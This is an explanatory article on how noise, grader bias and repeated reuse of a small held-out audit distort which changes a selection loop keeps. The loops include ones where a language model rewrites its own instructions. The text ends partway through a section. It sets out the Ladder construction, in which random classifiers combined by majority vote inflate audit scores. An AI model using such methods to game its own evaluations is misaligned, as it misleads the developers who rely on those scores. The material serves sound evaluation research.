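# Goodhart effects when a finite held-out audit is used to select changes

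## Using a held-out audit to choose between changes

In machine learning, a held-out audit is a set of tasks, with a grader, that developers exclude from a system's training and use to decide which changes to keep. A developer changes the prompt, the program around the model, the training method or the weights, runs the new version on the audit, and keeps it if it scores better than the old one. Other names for the audit are selection set, validation set and development set. Increasingly, a language model proposes the changes, including changes to its own instructions and code, and a program accepts or rejects each one without a person reading it.

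Developers care about true performance, meaning the expected result on the tasks that matter once the system is in use, judged by the standard that matters there. They cannot observe this directly, so they estimate it from an audit score on perhaps a few dozen or a few hundred items. Keeping the changes that score best favours real improvements, but it also favours changes that were lucky with those items or happen to suit a quirk of the grader. Economists use the term Goodhart's law for the way a measure loses its value once people use it to guide decisions. Researchers disagree about how much damage the effect does in this setting, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how the selection loop works and a little arithmetic about small samples.

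### The selection loop

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, describe the procedure in a form general enough to cover prompt optimizers, agents that revise their own memories and tools, and searches in which a language model rewrites programs. The loop starts from an incumbent, the version currently kept. A proposer (a person, a search program or the model itself) produces one or more candidates from it. Every candidate attempts the same n audit items as the incumbent, and the grader marks each answer 1 for right or 0 for wrong. The loop then computes each candidate's measured gain:

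measured gain = (1/n) × Σ [ r(candidate, xᵢ) − r(incumbent, xᵢ) ]

Here r(c, xᵢ) is the mark of version c on item i, and the sum runs over all n items. An acceptance rule keeps one candidate or none. The simplest rule, greedy acceptance, keeps the best-scoring candidate if its measured gain is positive. That candidate becomes the new incumbent, and the proposer starts the next cycle from it.

In Hu and Tang's experiments, small Qwen language models rewrote their own one-sentence instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type or solving grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. In each round, the model received the current instruction, a description of the task and four failures, and wrote four rewrites. The exploratory runs lasted twenty rounds, which makes eighty candidates scored on one audit. Some of the study's loops had an audit of only 16 items. The items stayed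 the same from round to round, as is usual. Earlier audit results can then influence later candidates scored on the same items, which is called adaptive reuse and causes additional problems.

### What an audit score contains

The audit score of a candidate c has three parts:

audit score(c) = true performance(c) + audit bias(c) + sampling noise(c)

Sampling noise is the error from having few audit items or few attempts at each item, and it shrinks as either number grows. Audit bias is the error that remains however many similar items the developers add, because the tasks or the grader measure something other than true performance. For example, if a coding audit's tests miss a certain kind of bug, programs with that bug will score too high.

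These errors can cause two different failures. The first is a wrong estimate of the winner's performance. For example, the kept version might score 80% on the audit but 74% in use. The gap, 6 points in this example (points are percentage points throughout), is the winner's inflation. The second failure is misordering, where a worse candidate ranks above a better one and the loop keeps it.

Either failure can occur without the other. Subtracting one candidate's score from another's shows why:

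score(A) − score(B) = [true(A) − true(B)] + [bias(A) − bias(B)] + [noise(A) − noise(B)]

An error that affects candidates A and B equally doesn't change which one scores higher. If the audit tasks are easier than real ones and this raises every candidate's score by 10 points, the ranking is still correct. But suppose A is truly 2 points better, and the grader favors long answers in a way that adds 3 points to B's score and none to A's. B then leads by 1 point on average. Adding audit items makes the wrong choice more likely, because it reduces the noise that might have put A ahead by chance but doesn't reduce B's false lead.

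Sampling noise, by contrast, averages out to zero before selection, so the score of a candidate picked in advance is right on average. The highest of several scores tends to be too high, even when the loop has picked the right winner, because a high score is partly due to luck. Hu and Tang therefore distinguish the inflation of a single version from the overstatement of a gain, which is the gain measured on the audit minus the true gain, or equivalently the final version's inflation minus the starting version's. With a very small audit, the overstatement can exceed the measured gain. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) reports a case with 24 audit items in which the measured progress was +2.39, on a scale of how well a model compresses data, while fresh data showed a loss of 1.50.

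### Paired comparison

How often noise leads to a wrong choice depends on how the loop compares candidates. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the analogy of an exam. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, the second may have had an easier exam. If both took the same exam, the 10-point gap is stronger evidence that the second student is better. Paired comparison gives every system the same items and compares the results item by item. The formula for the measured gain above already has this form.

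On any single item, the difference between two systems' scores is +1 if only the first is right, −1 if only the second is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. Only the items with a nonzero difference carry information about which system is better. If exactly one of two prompts is right on 20 items in a 500-item audit, and they tie on the rest, the choice between them depends only on those 20 items.

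Let q be the share of items on which the systems differ, and Δ the true difference in accuracy. The square of the per-item difference is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so the per-item difference has variance v = q − Δ², and its average over n independent items has variance v/n. For small Δ, v is nearly q. Hu and Tang measured values of v between about 0.03 and 0.2 for rewrites of a single instruction. The standard deviation of the measured gain, √(v/n), is then between 4 and 11 percentage points with 16 items and between 1 and 3 with 256. The loop is unlikely to distinguish candidates whose accuracies differ by much less than that.

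Pairing, or testing both systems on the same items, reduces the variance of their measured difference because two systems tend to succeed and fail on the same items. If each system answers a separate set of items, and both have an accuracy near 50%, the per-item variance of the difference is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Wang found that pairing typically cuts this to about half for two different language models, and expects it to be smaller still for closely related models, as the candidates in a loop usually are. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models near 50% need to differ by 11 points for conventional statistical significance without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over many attempts at each problem.

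### How often the worse candidate wins

Suppose two candidates differ by 2 points in true performance and give different results on 10% of items. In an audit of 100 items, about ten items would distinguish them, with the better candidate expected to do better on six and the worse one on four. This is close to ten tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, so it would not be surprising if the worse candidate scored higher.

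Here v = 0.10 − 0.02² = 0.0996, so with 100 items the measured difference has a standard deviation of √(0.0996/100), or about 3.2 points, around a true value of 2. On a normal approximation, the worse candidate ranks first with probability 0.26, counting half of the ties, which occur in roughly one such audit in ten. With 1,000 items, the standard deviation drops to 1 point and the probability to 0.02.

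The same calculation for other audit sizes, and for candidates that disagree more, gives these probabilities that the worse of two candidates ranks first, always with a true gap of 2 points:

| Audit items | Same items, candidates differ on 10% | Same items, candidates differ on 20% | Separate items for each candidate, accuracy near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 250 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
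| 500 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

An unpaired audit of 500 items is thus no better at this choice than a paired one of 100. The true gap matters even more than the rate of disagreement, because noise falls with the square root of n, so halving the gap does as much harm as discarding three quarters of the items. Experiments in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* found an exponent of −0.527, close to the theoretical −0.5. Small improvements therefore take many items to verify. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines how many items an evaluator needs to certify a compressed model. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the median requirement is 962 items at a margin of 3 points, 2,164 at 2 points and 8,656 at 1 point.

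The 10% in the example is realistic. *FAER* (2026), a study of methods for choosing which recorded solutions to train a model on, found that the resulting models disagreed with the original on 10% to 12% of 256 GSM8K problems. By the study's formula, fixed in advance, a true difference from the original had to be about 6 points for a test to detect it 80% of the time. The best and worst methods were 2.7 points apart. Models from different companies can be just as hard to separate. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) reports that three of four models (GPT, Gemini and Qwen) could not be reliably ranked against each other on the 253 items of a financial-text benchmark, even with paired resampling.

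The audit can still help a developer choose between two versions when a significance test cannot rule out luck as the reason for the difference in scores. The loop requires the developer to keep one version or the other, and a developer with no other evidence does better by keeping the one with the higher score. At 100 items that choice is right about three times in four, so the ranking remains uncertain.

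### Why a fixed audit preserves a wrong order

The natural response to a noisy score is to run the evaluation again and average. This works for part of the noise only. Wang splits the total into two parts. Prediction noise arises because a language model, which samples its answers at random, may solve an item on one attempt and miss it on the next. Data noise arises because the audit holds one particular set of items, when another equally good set would have given other scores. The two variances add up to the total, and with R attempts at each item the variance of the measured difference becomes

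(data variance + prediction variance / R) / n

As R grows, the second term approaches zero and the first doesn't change. Wang gives the example of two deterministic models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Repeating the test would always give the same scores. But the number of questions a model gets right varies by about 5 from one set of 100 to another, so a lead of 2 could easily be due to which questions were drawn.

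If the audit items happen to suit the worse candidate, it will score higher on every rerun with those items, and this consistency may look like confirmation. Using new items is the only remedy for noise that helps with this problem.

How much of the misordering remains after unlimited reruns depends on the relative sizes of data noise and prediction noise. Wang's measurements are fairly encouraging, because prediction noise, which reruns average out, was usually the larger of the two in comparisons between language models at ordinary sampling settings. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. It was about a sixth for two training runs from the same starting point, tested on the software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In the example of two candidates 2 points apart on 100 items, unlimited reruns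 would reduce the chance of misordering from 0.26 to practically nothing if the ratio were one sixth, but only to 0.19 if the two parts had equal variance. If the systems answer deterministically, it stays at 0.26. A loop that scores each candidate once and stores the result gets none of this reduction, because the stored score includes the noise from that single run as well as the noise from the choice of items.

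In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) measured how well smaller audits preserve a ranking of models. They had scored five open models on 200 items from GSM8K and 200 from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, to find out whether the models had seen the published wording before. They then treated each set of 200 as the full population, drew 2,000 random subsets at each of several sizes, and checked whether each subset ranked the models as the full set did. With 100 items, the average subset put 97% of model pairs in the same order as the full set on GSM8K and 94% on ARC. But only 62% of the GSM8K subsets and 49% of the ARC subsets recovered the exact order of all five models. With 25 items, these figures fell to 39% and 15%.

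The two results are consistent. Five models make ten pairs, so a 3% error rate gives about one wrong pair in every three subsets, which makes the full order wrong in roughly a third of them. Most of the errors come from one pair on each benchmark, two models whose scores were only 1 point apart. That gap is smaller than the audit's margin of error at any size below the full set. The other pairs were easier to tell apart.

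The 97% overstates how often a selection loop would choose correctly, for two reasons. First, "correct" here means agreement with the 200-item sample, which may itself favor some models by chance. Each subset is part of that sample, so agreement is higher than it would be with a fresh set of items. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports a similar result on the TruthfulQA benchmark, with the same limitation. Random subsets of 476 of the 790 question pairs ranked 14 models much as the full set did, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.91, which still leaves about four of the 91 pairs of models in a different order from the full set. Second, these models differ in size and come from different makers, while the candidates in a loop are variations on a single system, often within a few points of each other. The hard pair in Opoku and Banahene's ranking is therefore the typical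 pair in a loop.

In a separate experiment in the same work, Opoku and Banahene deliberately trained four models on leaked benchmark items to see how much of the resulting gain would remain after the questions were reworded. They then repeated each model's training with three more random seeds. The reruns did not narrow the interval around their main estimate, because every run used the same items and adding seeds could not average out the chance variation in which items were included.

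### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart stated Goodhart's law in a 1975 paper on UK monetary policy, published by the Reserve Bank of Australia. He wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ..." In a selection loop, the regularity is that versions with higher audit scores also tend to perform better in use, and the pressure comes from keeping only the high-scoring versions.

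*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the mechanisms behind the law into four variants. In the regressional variant, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal, so the winner predictably falls short of its score. In the extremal variant, selection reaches scores so extreme that the relation between measure and goal seen in ordinary cases no longer holds. In the causal variant, the person in charge intervenes to raise the measure, and the intervention breaks the measure's link to the goal. In the adversarial variant, another agent with its own goals exploits the measure, knowing that others will select on it.

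Sampling noise causes the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable with any inexact measure. Audit bias can cause all four of their variants. The regressional variant is the mildest in one respect. In their simplest model, where the measure equals the goal plus random noise, choosing high scorers still raises the goal on average, but by less than the scores suggest.

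That reassurance holds only if the candidates really differ in quality and some are better than the incumbent. Hu and Tang work through a case where every candidate is truly 1 point worse than the incumbent it would replace. The two differ on 10% of items, and the loop tests one candidate per round on a fresh audit of 100 items. In about a third of the rounds, noise puts the candidate ahead and greedy acceptance falsely promotes it. After twenty rounds, true performance has fallen by about 6 points, while the log shows about six changes, each with a positive measured gain. An audit of 1,000 items would cut the rate of false promotion to about 15%, while testing several candidates per round would raise it.

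## The case for trusting the choice but discounting the score

The mildest view of the problem is that noise distorts the winner's score but does little harm to the choice. A loop that keeps the highest scorer will overstate its progress, but if every candidate's score is equally noisy, no other candidate is a better choice. On this view, developers can keep selecting as before but should expect the winner to perform worse than its audit score. The argument comes from decision analysis and statistics, which also provide a formula for the discount, but it depends on conditions that selection loops often fail to meet.

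### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when a decision maker takes the option with the highest estimated value, that option tends to turn out worse than estimated. This happens even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average before selection. The highest of several audit scores tends to be too high for the same reason. Smith and Winkler used Harrison and March's (1984) term "postdecision surprise" for the difference between the result and the estimate, and the optimizer's curse is that this surprise is negative on average. Researchers who study experiments and self-improvement loops also call the effect the winner's curse, a name from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win it and overpay.

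Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that takes one line. Let W be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best. Then

estimate(W) − true(W) ≥ estimate(W) − true(B) ≥ estimate(B) − true(B)

The first inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than B, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than W. The last expression averages zero because B's estimate is unbiased and the identity of B doesn't depend on the estimates. So the winner's estimate is, on average, either too high or correct. The proof doesn't assume that errors are normally distributed or independent across options.

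The size of the curse depends on how many options there are and how much their true values differ. In the examples that Ben-Haim reproduces from Smith and Winkler, all options have the same true value and independent, normally distributed errors. The winner's estimate is then too high on average by 0.85 standard deviations of the noise with three options, 1.03 with four, and 1.54 with ten. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options with equally spaced true values. If neighboring options are one standard deviation of noise apart, the average overestimate falls to 0.54 standard deviations, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. Because of a simulation error, the original paper gave average overestimates of only 0.22 and 0.05, which made the curse seem to shrink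 faster with spacing than it does.

These figures support trusting the choice. Disappointment is greatest when all the options are equally good, and then the decision maker loses nothing whichever one they pick. As the options move apart, mistakes lose more value but also become rarer.

The curse is smaller when the options share errors. In Smith and Winkler's example, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors always agree, the winner's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, so the curse disappears. Candidates in a loop are somewhere between these cases because they usually attempt the same audit items and share some of their errors.

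Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, make the same distinction between a wrong estimate and a wrong choice for companies that test several versions of a product on random groups of customers. They measure the harm from a wrong choice as regret, which is the true value of the best version minus the true value of the version chosen. A correction that lowers the winner's estimate without changing which version wins therefore doesn't change regret.

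After simulating tests of two versions on 20 to 100 people, Berman and colleagues recommend taking the version with the higher average when the aim is to minimize regret. No method did best at every task. When the two versions were similar, the most accurate estimate of the winner's value came from choosing on one half of the data, estimating on the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging. But choosing on half the data is less reliable than choosing on all of it. Corrections can also make an estimate so variable that a company can no longer tell with confidence whether the winner is worth adopting over its existing version.

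### How large the discount should be

Suppose the candidates' true performance is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the audit adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation e. A candidate scores m, and the developer wants the best estimate of its true performance t.

A value of t is plausible if it is close to μ, where most candidates are, and also close to m, the observed score. The bell curves for the two conditions multiply, and their product is highest where

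(m − t) / e² = (t − μ) / s²

The product is itself a bell curve, so its peak is also its average. Solving for t gives the estimate:

estimated true performance = μ + h² (m − μ), where h² = s² / (s² + e²)

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls every score toward the average. The factor h² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. If the audit is very precise, h² is close to 1 and the scores hardly move. If noise is much larger than the real differences, h² is close to 0 and nearly all of the winner's lead disappears. Animal breeders use the same calculation to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will inherit.

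When h² is the same for every candidate, shrinkage changes the gaps between candidates' scores but not their order. The top scorer therefore stays the same, which is the mathematical basis for trusting the choice. The shrunken estimate needs no further correction for the developer having picked the maximum, because it is already the average true performance of candidates with that score, however the developer uses the score.

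Hu and Tang use this model to calculate what selection achieves in one round. Let κ be the expected maximum of K independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. The winner's average lead over the average candidate is then

measured lead = κ √(s² + e²)

true lead = h² × measured lead

Suppose 16 candidates' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and the audit noise has a standard deviation of 4. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(4 + 16), or about 4.5, so the winner leads the average by about 7.9 measured points. Since h² is 4/20, or 0.2, its true lead is only 1.6 points. Sixteen times as many audit items would cut the noise to 1 point. The winner's measured lead would fall to about 4.0, but its true lead would rise to 3.2, close to the 3.5 that a perfect audit would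 achieve.

The same calculation with other numbers of candidates gives these average leads, in points:

| Candidates | Measured lead, noise 4 | True lead, noise 4 | Measured lead, noise 1 | True lead, noise 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 7.9 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 4.5 |

In this model, testing more candidates at the same noise level always raises both the true lead and the overstatement. But if the total number of graded answers is fixed, testing more candidates can lower the true lead. If the noise variance is 0.1 per item, noise of 4 points corresponds to about 62 items per candidate, so testing 16 candidates takes about 1,000 graded answers. Spreading the same 1,000 answers over 64 candidates leaves about 16 items for each, which doubles the noise to 8 points and lowers the true lead from 1.6 points to 1.1.

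To apply the discount, a developer needs s and e. The item-by-item results give e, as in the previous section, and subtracting e² from the variance of the candidates' scores gives an estimate of s², which is rough when there are only a few candidates. Hu and Tang found that the model predicted the shrinkage in their own loops fairly well. The formula assumes normal errors, and heavier-tailed errors can weaken or even eliminate the link between a higher score and higher true performance.

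### When candidates have unequal noise

The ranking is safe from shrinkage only if every candidate's score is equally noisy. Suppose candidates have an average true gain of 0 and a spread of 2 points. Candidate A has a measured gain of 4 with noise of 1, and candidate B has a measured gain of 6 with noise of 4. Their estimated true gains are

A: 4 × 4/(4 + 1) = 3.2

B: 6 × 4/(4 + 16) = 1.2

B has the higher score, but A is the better choice by 2 points. A loop that ranks candidates by raw score favors those it has measured least precisely. If many candidates are equally good, the top score will usually belong to one with a noisier measurement.

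This can easily happen in a selection loop. Some loops test each candidate on a small batch of tasks and continue only with the promising ones, so scores in the same list may come from different numbers of items. Noise can differ even when every candidate attempts the same items, because the variance of a measured gain depends on how many answers the candidate changes. On 100 items, a small edit that changes the result on 2% of items has noise of about 1.4 points, while a rewrite that changes 20% has noise of about 4.5. A loop that ranks by measured gain therefore tends to favor large changes, even if they are no better on average than small ones.

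Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate according to its noise, then choosing the highest result. Berman and colleagues describe a version that estimates the average and spread from the data. They point out that the estimated spread is unreliable with few options, and that shrinkage can undervalue an option that really is far better than the rest.

Ben-Haim raises the more basic objection that the decision maker may have no good source for the probability distributions the method needs. He proposes choosing the option that can tolerate the largest error and still be good enough. For an estimate m with uncertainty e and a required value r, this tolerance is (m − r)/e. If the loop requires only that a change do no harm, r is 0. Candidate A then has a tolerance of 4 and candidate B has 1.5, so A ranks first, as it does after shrinkage. If the developer needs a gain of at least 5 points,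 A's estimate falls short, and only B has any tolerance. His method avoids assumptions about the pool of candidates, but its answer depends on what the developer requires.

### When most proposals are harmful

Besides comparing candidates with one another, a loop must decide whether the winner should replace the incumbent. The incumbent may have survived earlier rounds or come from careful human work, while the candidates are new changes to it. If most changes to a good system make it worse, as Hu and Tang observed after the first rewrite in their loops, the average true gain μ is negative. A small measured gain is then weak evidence of a real one.

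The clearest case is the loop from the previous section, which tests one candidate per round on a fresh audit, with every candidate truly 1 point worse than the incumbent. With noise of 4 points, greedy acceptance keeps such a candidate with probability 0.40, so the loop loses 0.4 points per round on average. The average accepted change is logged as a gain of about 2.9 points. Over twenty rounds, the logged gains would add up to about 23 points, while true performance would fall by about 8.

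Shrinking the scores in the log would correct them but would not stop the decline, because the mistake is in accepting the candidates. More selection pressure also increases the loss in this case. With four such candidates per round and independent errors, the probability that at least one beats the incumbent rises to 0.87, and the expected loss rises to 0.87 points per round.

Hu and Tang derive the acceptance rule that maximizes the expected true gain in a single round. The loop should accept the winner only if its estimated true gain is positive, in other words if

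μ + h² (m − μ) > 0

Here μ is now the average true gain of a candidate over the incumbent, and m is the measured gain. Dividing by h² and using 1/h² = 1 + e²/s² turns this into a threshold for the measured gain:

m > −μ e² / s²

Greedy acceptance uses a threshold of 0, which is correct only if the average candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent. If the average candidate is 1 point worse, with a true spread of 2 points and noise of 4 points, the threshold is 1 × 4²/2² = 4 points. If the noise falls to 1 point, the threshold drops to 0.25 points. If all candidates are equally harmful, the true spread is 0 and no measured gain justifies accepting one.

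A one-sided significance test at the 5% level requires a measured gain of about 1.64e, or 6.6 points when noise is 4 points, whatever the developer knows about the candidates. The Bayes threshold can be far lower, and even negative if most candidates are improvements. In Hu and Tang's pilot runs on a question-sorting task, first rewrites of a one-sentence instruction improved it by 5.6 points on average, with a spread of 8.6. Later rewrites made it worse by 9.4 points on average, with a spread of 7.1. With noise of 4 points, the formula gives a threshold of −1.2 for the first rewrite and +3.0 for later ones. Hu and Tang also required a positive measured gain, so they never used a negative threshold.

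The threshold matters less with a larger audit, which has less noise. In the earlier example, the average candidate is 1 point worse than the incumbent, with a spread of 2 points and one candidate per round. With noise of 4, greedy acceptance loses 0.06 points per round on average, and the Bayes threshold gains 0.06. With noise of 1, both rules gain about 0.32. Reducing the noise therefore helps far more here than choosing the right threshold. Testing more candidates also helps, because the candidates in this example differ in true quality. With 16 candidates and noise of 4, the winner is 1.6 points better than the average candidate, so greedy acceptance gains about 0.6 points per round even though most candidates are harmful.

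These calculations treat the candidates' errors as independent, but in a real loop all measured gains in a round include the same incumbent's score. If the incumbent happened to do badly on these items, every candidate looks better than it is. Hu and Tang's full formula therefore separately shrinks each candidate's lead over the group and the group's lead over the incumbent. Suppose four candidates have a spread of 2 points, an average true gain of 0 and noise of 4 points, and half of the noise variance comes from the shared error. The formula keeps a third of a candidate's lead over the group, but only one eleventh of the group's lead over the incumbent. If all four candidates scored 5 points above the incumbent, their estimated true gains would be less than half a point each, because an unlucky incumbent is a more likely explanation than four good ideas.

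The Bayes rule maximizes the gain from one round but does not account for how accepting a change affects later rounds. It also requires the developer to know the average and spread of the candidates' true gains, which change as the incumbent improves. In Hu and Tang's tests on complete runs, the rule did no better than greedy acceptance.

### What a loop records when nothing improves

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzes a "null loop", in which every candidate has the same true performance as the starting system. This shows how much apparent progress comes from selection alone. The loop scores the starting system and N candidates on one fixed audit, and accepts a candidate whenever its score exceeds the incumbent's stored score. The errors in these scores are independent and have the same distribution.

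Under these rules, the loop accepts a candidate exactly when its score is the highest so far. When the loop has scored i systems, counting the starting one, each is equally likely to have the highest score. The latest one therefore sets a new record with probability 1/i. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of acceptances:

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

The expected number of acceptances is 2.9 for 25 candidates, 4.2 for 99 and 6.5 for 1,000. Nearly half of the 4.2 acceptances occur among the first nine candidates. Later acceptances are rare because the incumbent's score is already a lucky one. The resulting curve rises quickly and then levels off, as it would if the changes were real improvements and the easy ones were found first.

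With normal errors and N candidates, the expected reported gain is the standard deviation of the errors times the expected maximum of N + 1 standard normal draws. For 99 candidates that is 2.51 standard deviations, so an audit whose errors have a standard deviation of 4 points would show an improvement of about 10 points. The expected gain on a separate test is zero if that test's errors are unrelated to the selection. The false gain depends on the total number of candidates the loop has scored, so it is the same for ten rounds of ten candidates as for a hundred rounds of one.

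In the null loop, all the systems are equally good, so selection does no harm, but the correct discount on the reported gain is 100%. This fits the view that the choice deserves more trust than the score. The null loop also accepts changes at a different rate from the loop with harmful candidates. A loop that tests the incumbent and one equally good candidate on new items each round will accept about half of the candidates indefinitely. The null loop stops accepting them because it keeps the incumbent's lucky score on a fixed audit.

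Chen and colleagues present these numbers as a reference point that real loops may fall above or below. Candidates that attempt the same items have correlated errors, and with perfectly correlated errors the loop would accept nothing. The count also changes if the rule requires a minimum gain or if proposals respond to earlier results. A developer can measure the effect directly by running the same loop with shuffled feedback, or with proposals that cannot help, and seeing how much it appears to improve.

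### Repeated selection in evolution

Selection on noisy scores may also have effects that a single-round calculation does not show. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2026) studies such effects in a model of biological evolution. Each individual has a genetic value and a visible trait, which equals the genetic value plus random noise that offspring do not inherit. In each generation, the individuals with the highest trait values survive and reproduce, and each child receives its parent's genetic value plus a random mutation. Selection is stronger when fewer individuals survive.

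Letting fewer individuals reproduce speeds up genetic improvement up to a certain point, then slows it down. In the mathematical version of the model, which assumes a very large population, the best genetic value among the children always survives if selection is weaker than this critical strength and never survives if it is stronger. The few children with exceptional genetic values mostly have ordinary luck, which isn't enough when only a tiny share of the population can survive. Individuals with somewhat worse genes and extraordinary luck then take all the places.

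The critical strength depends on the noise. Talyigás and colleagues derive an exact formula for mutations and noise that follow a Laplace distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution. If the noise is three times as large as the typical mutation, improvement is fastest when about the square root of the population survives, or roughly 300 out of 100,000, and is slower when only 10 survive. If the noise is smaller than the typical mutation, stronger selection is always better. These numbers are approximate for real populations because the model approaches its large-population limit very slowly. Simulations with normal distributions gave qualitatively similar results.

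Overly strong selection also reduces variety. When noise is three times the size of a typical mutation and selection is stronger than the critical point, the theory predicts that two randomly chosen individuals had a common ancestor only about three generations earlier. This means the population repeatedly restarts from a few lucky individuals.

This is a problem for the simplest form of the view, in which more selection always yields a better winner, as in the table above. The slowdown comes from repeated selection, and Talyigás and colleagues note that the short-term response does not reveal it. The model is closer to a system that keeps a pool of versions and builds each generation from the survivors than to a loop with one incumbent. All parents in the model die after reproducing, so an individual with a good genetic value is lost if it is passed over once. A loop with one incumbent keeps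 that version until another outscores it, and a developer can store the rejected versions and test them again.

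## The case that repeated use invalidates an audit

In most loops, the proposer sees earlier audit results and uses them to write the next candidates. This undermines the argument for trusting the choice, which assumes that a candidate's audit error is random and unrelated to how the candidate was produced. Over many rounds, the held-out items shape the system much as training data would, and a high score on them becomes a weaker predictor of performance on new items.

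This view comes from adaptive data analysis, which studies analyses chosen using the results of earlier analyses on the same data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) began the formal study of this problem. The view is more pessimistic about both the audit score and the choice of candidate. An audit can overestimate candidates built from its feedback by more than it overestimates candidates built without it, so a selection loop may choose them for that reason alone.

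### How fast the error can grow

Suppose a developer fixes k candidates before drawing an audit of n items. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that one candidate's audit accuracy differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²n). The probability that this happens to any of the k candidates is at most k times as large:

P(some error exceeds ε) ≤ 2k exp(−2ε²n)

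Setting the right side equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

With 1,000 items and δ = 0.05, the largest error is at most 6.4 points among 100 candidates and at most 8.0 points among 10,000. Testing a hundred times as many candidates raises the bound by less than 2 points because the bound depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm.

The calculation fails if the candidates depend on the audit. Hoeffding's inequality covers a candidate that exists before the audit items are drawn, but in a loop, errors in early scores help determine the later candidates. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) state in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the worst error grows like √(log(k)/n) for k candidates fixed in advance, but can grow like √(k/n) when the k candidates are chosen adaptively.

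A developer would get the second rate by cutting the audit into k separate pieces and using each once, since an audit of n/k items has an error of about √(k/n). In the worst case, then, reusing the whole audit is no more reliable than splitting it.

### A winner made from coin tosses

A simple construction reaches the faster rate. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes it as an attack on machine learning competitions, where participants submit answers and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Suppose the audit consists of n yes-or-no questions and the participant knows none of the answers.

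1. Generate k classifiers that answer every question at random.
2. Submit each one and record its audit score.
3. Keep those that got at least half of the questions right.
4. Build a final classifier that gives the majority answer of the ones kept.

The final classifier is still no better than chance on new questions, so its true accuracy is 50%, but its audit accuracy is much higher. Suppose the audit has 4,000 questions and there are 1,000 random classifiers. About 500 survive the third step, with an average audit accuracy of about 50.6%. The number of them that answer a given audit question correctly therefore averages about 253, which is 3 more than half, with a standard deviation of 11. As a result, the majority vote is right on about 61% of the audit questions.

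In general, about k/2 are kept, and each is right on each audit question with probability 1/2 + 0.4/√n. By a normal approximation, their majority vote has an audit accuracy of Φ(0.56 √(k/n)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For small k/n, this is 50% plus about 22 points times √(k/n), the rate Feldman and colleagues give.

The same approximation shows how much worse this is than keeping the best of the k random classifiers, again with 4,000 questions:

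| Random classifiers | Audit accuracy of the best one | Audit accuracy of the majority vote | True accuracy of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52% | 54% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 61% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 53% | 71% | 50% |

None of the individual scores would look suspicious, but combining them inflates the final score because hundreds of tiny errors all lean toward the audit's answers. This can also lead to the wrong choice of classifier. A real classifier with a true accuracy of 55% would score about 55% on this audit and lose to the 1,000 coin tossers. Shrinking both scores by the same factor would not correct the ranking, because the two errors come from different distributions.

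The random classifiers don't depend on one another's scores. As Feldman and colleagues point out, only the final combination uses the audit results, so a single adaptive step is enough. The analyst doesn't need to intend any harm, either. Dwork and colleagues give an example in which an analyst has n samples of d measurements, all noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The analyst checks whether each measurement's sample average is positive or negative, then adds the measurements together, giving each one that sign and a weight of 1/√d. The true average of this combination is 0, but its expected average on the same samples is √(2d/(πn)), or about 0.8 when there are as many measurements as samples. A developer who tests many small changes separately and then merges those that helped follows a similar procedure.

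### The random-label experiment

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who follows ordinary practice and checks every step on held-out data. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 examples, with 10,000 normally distributed attributes per example. The labels were random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

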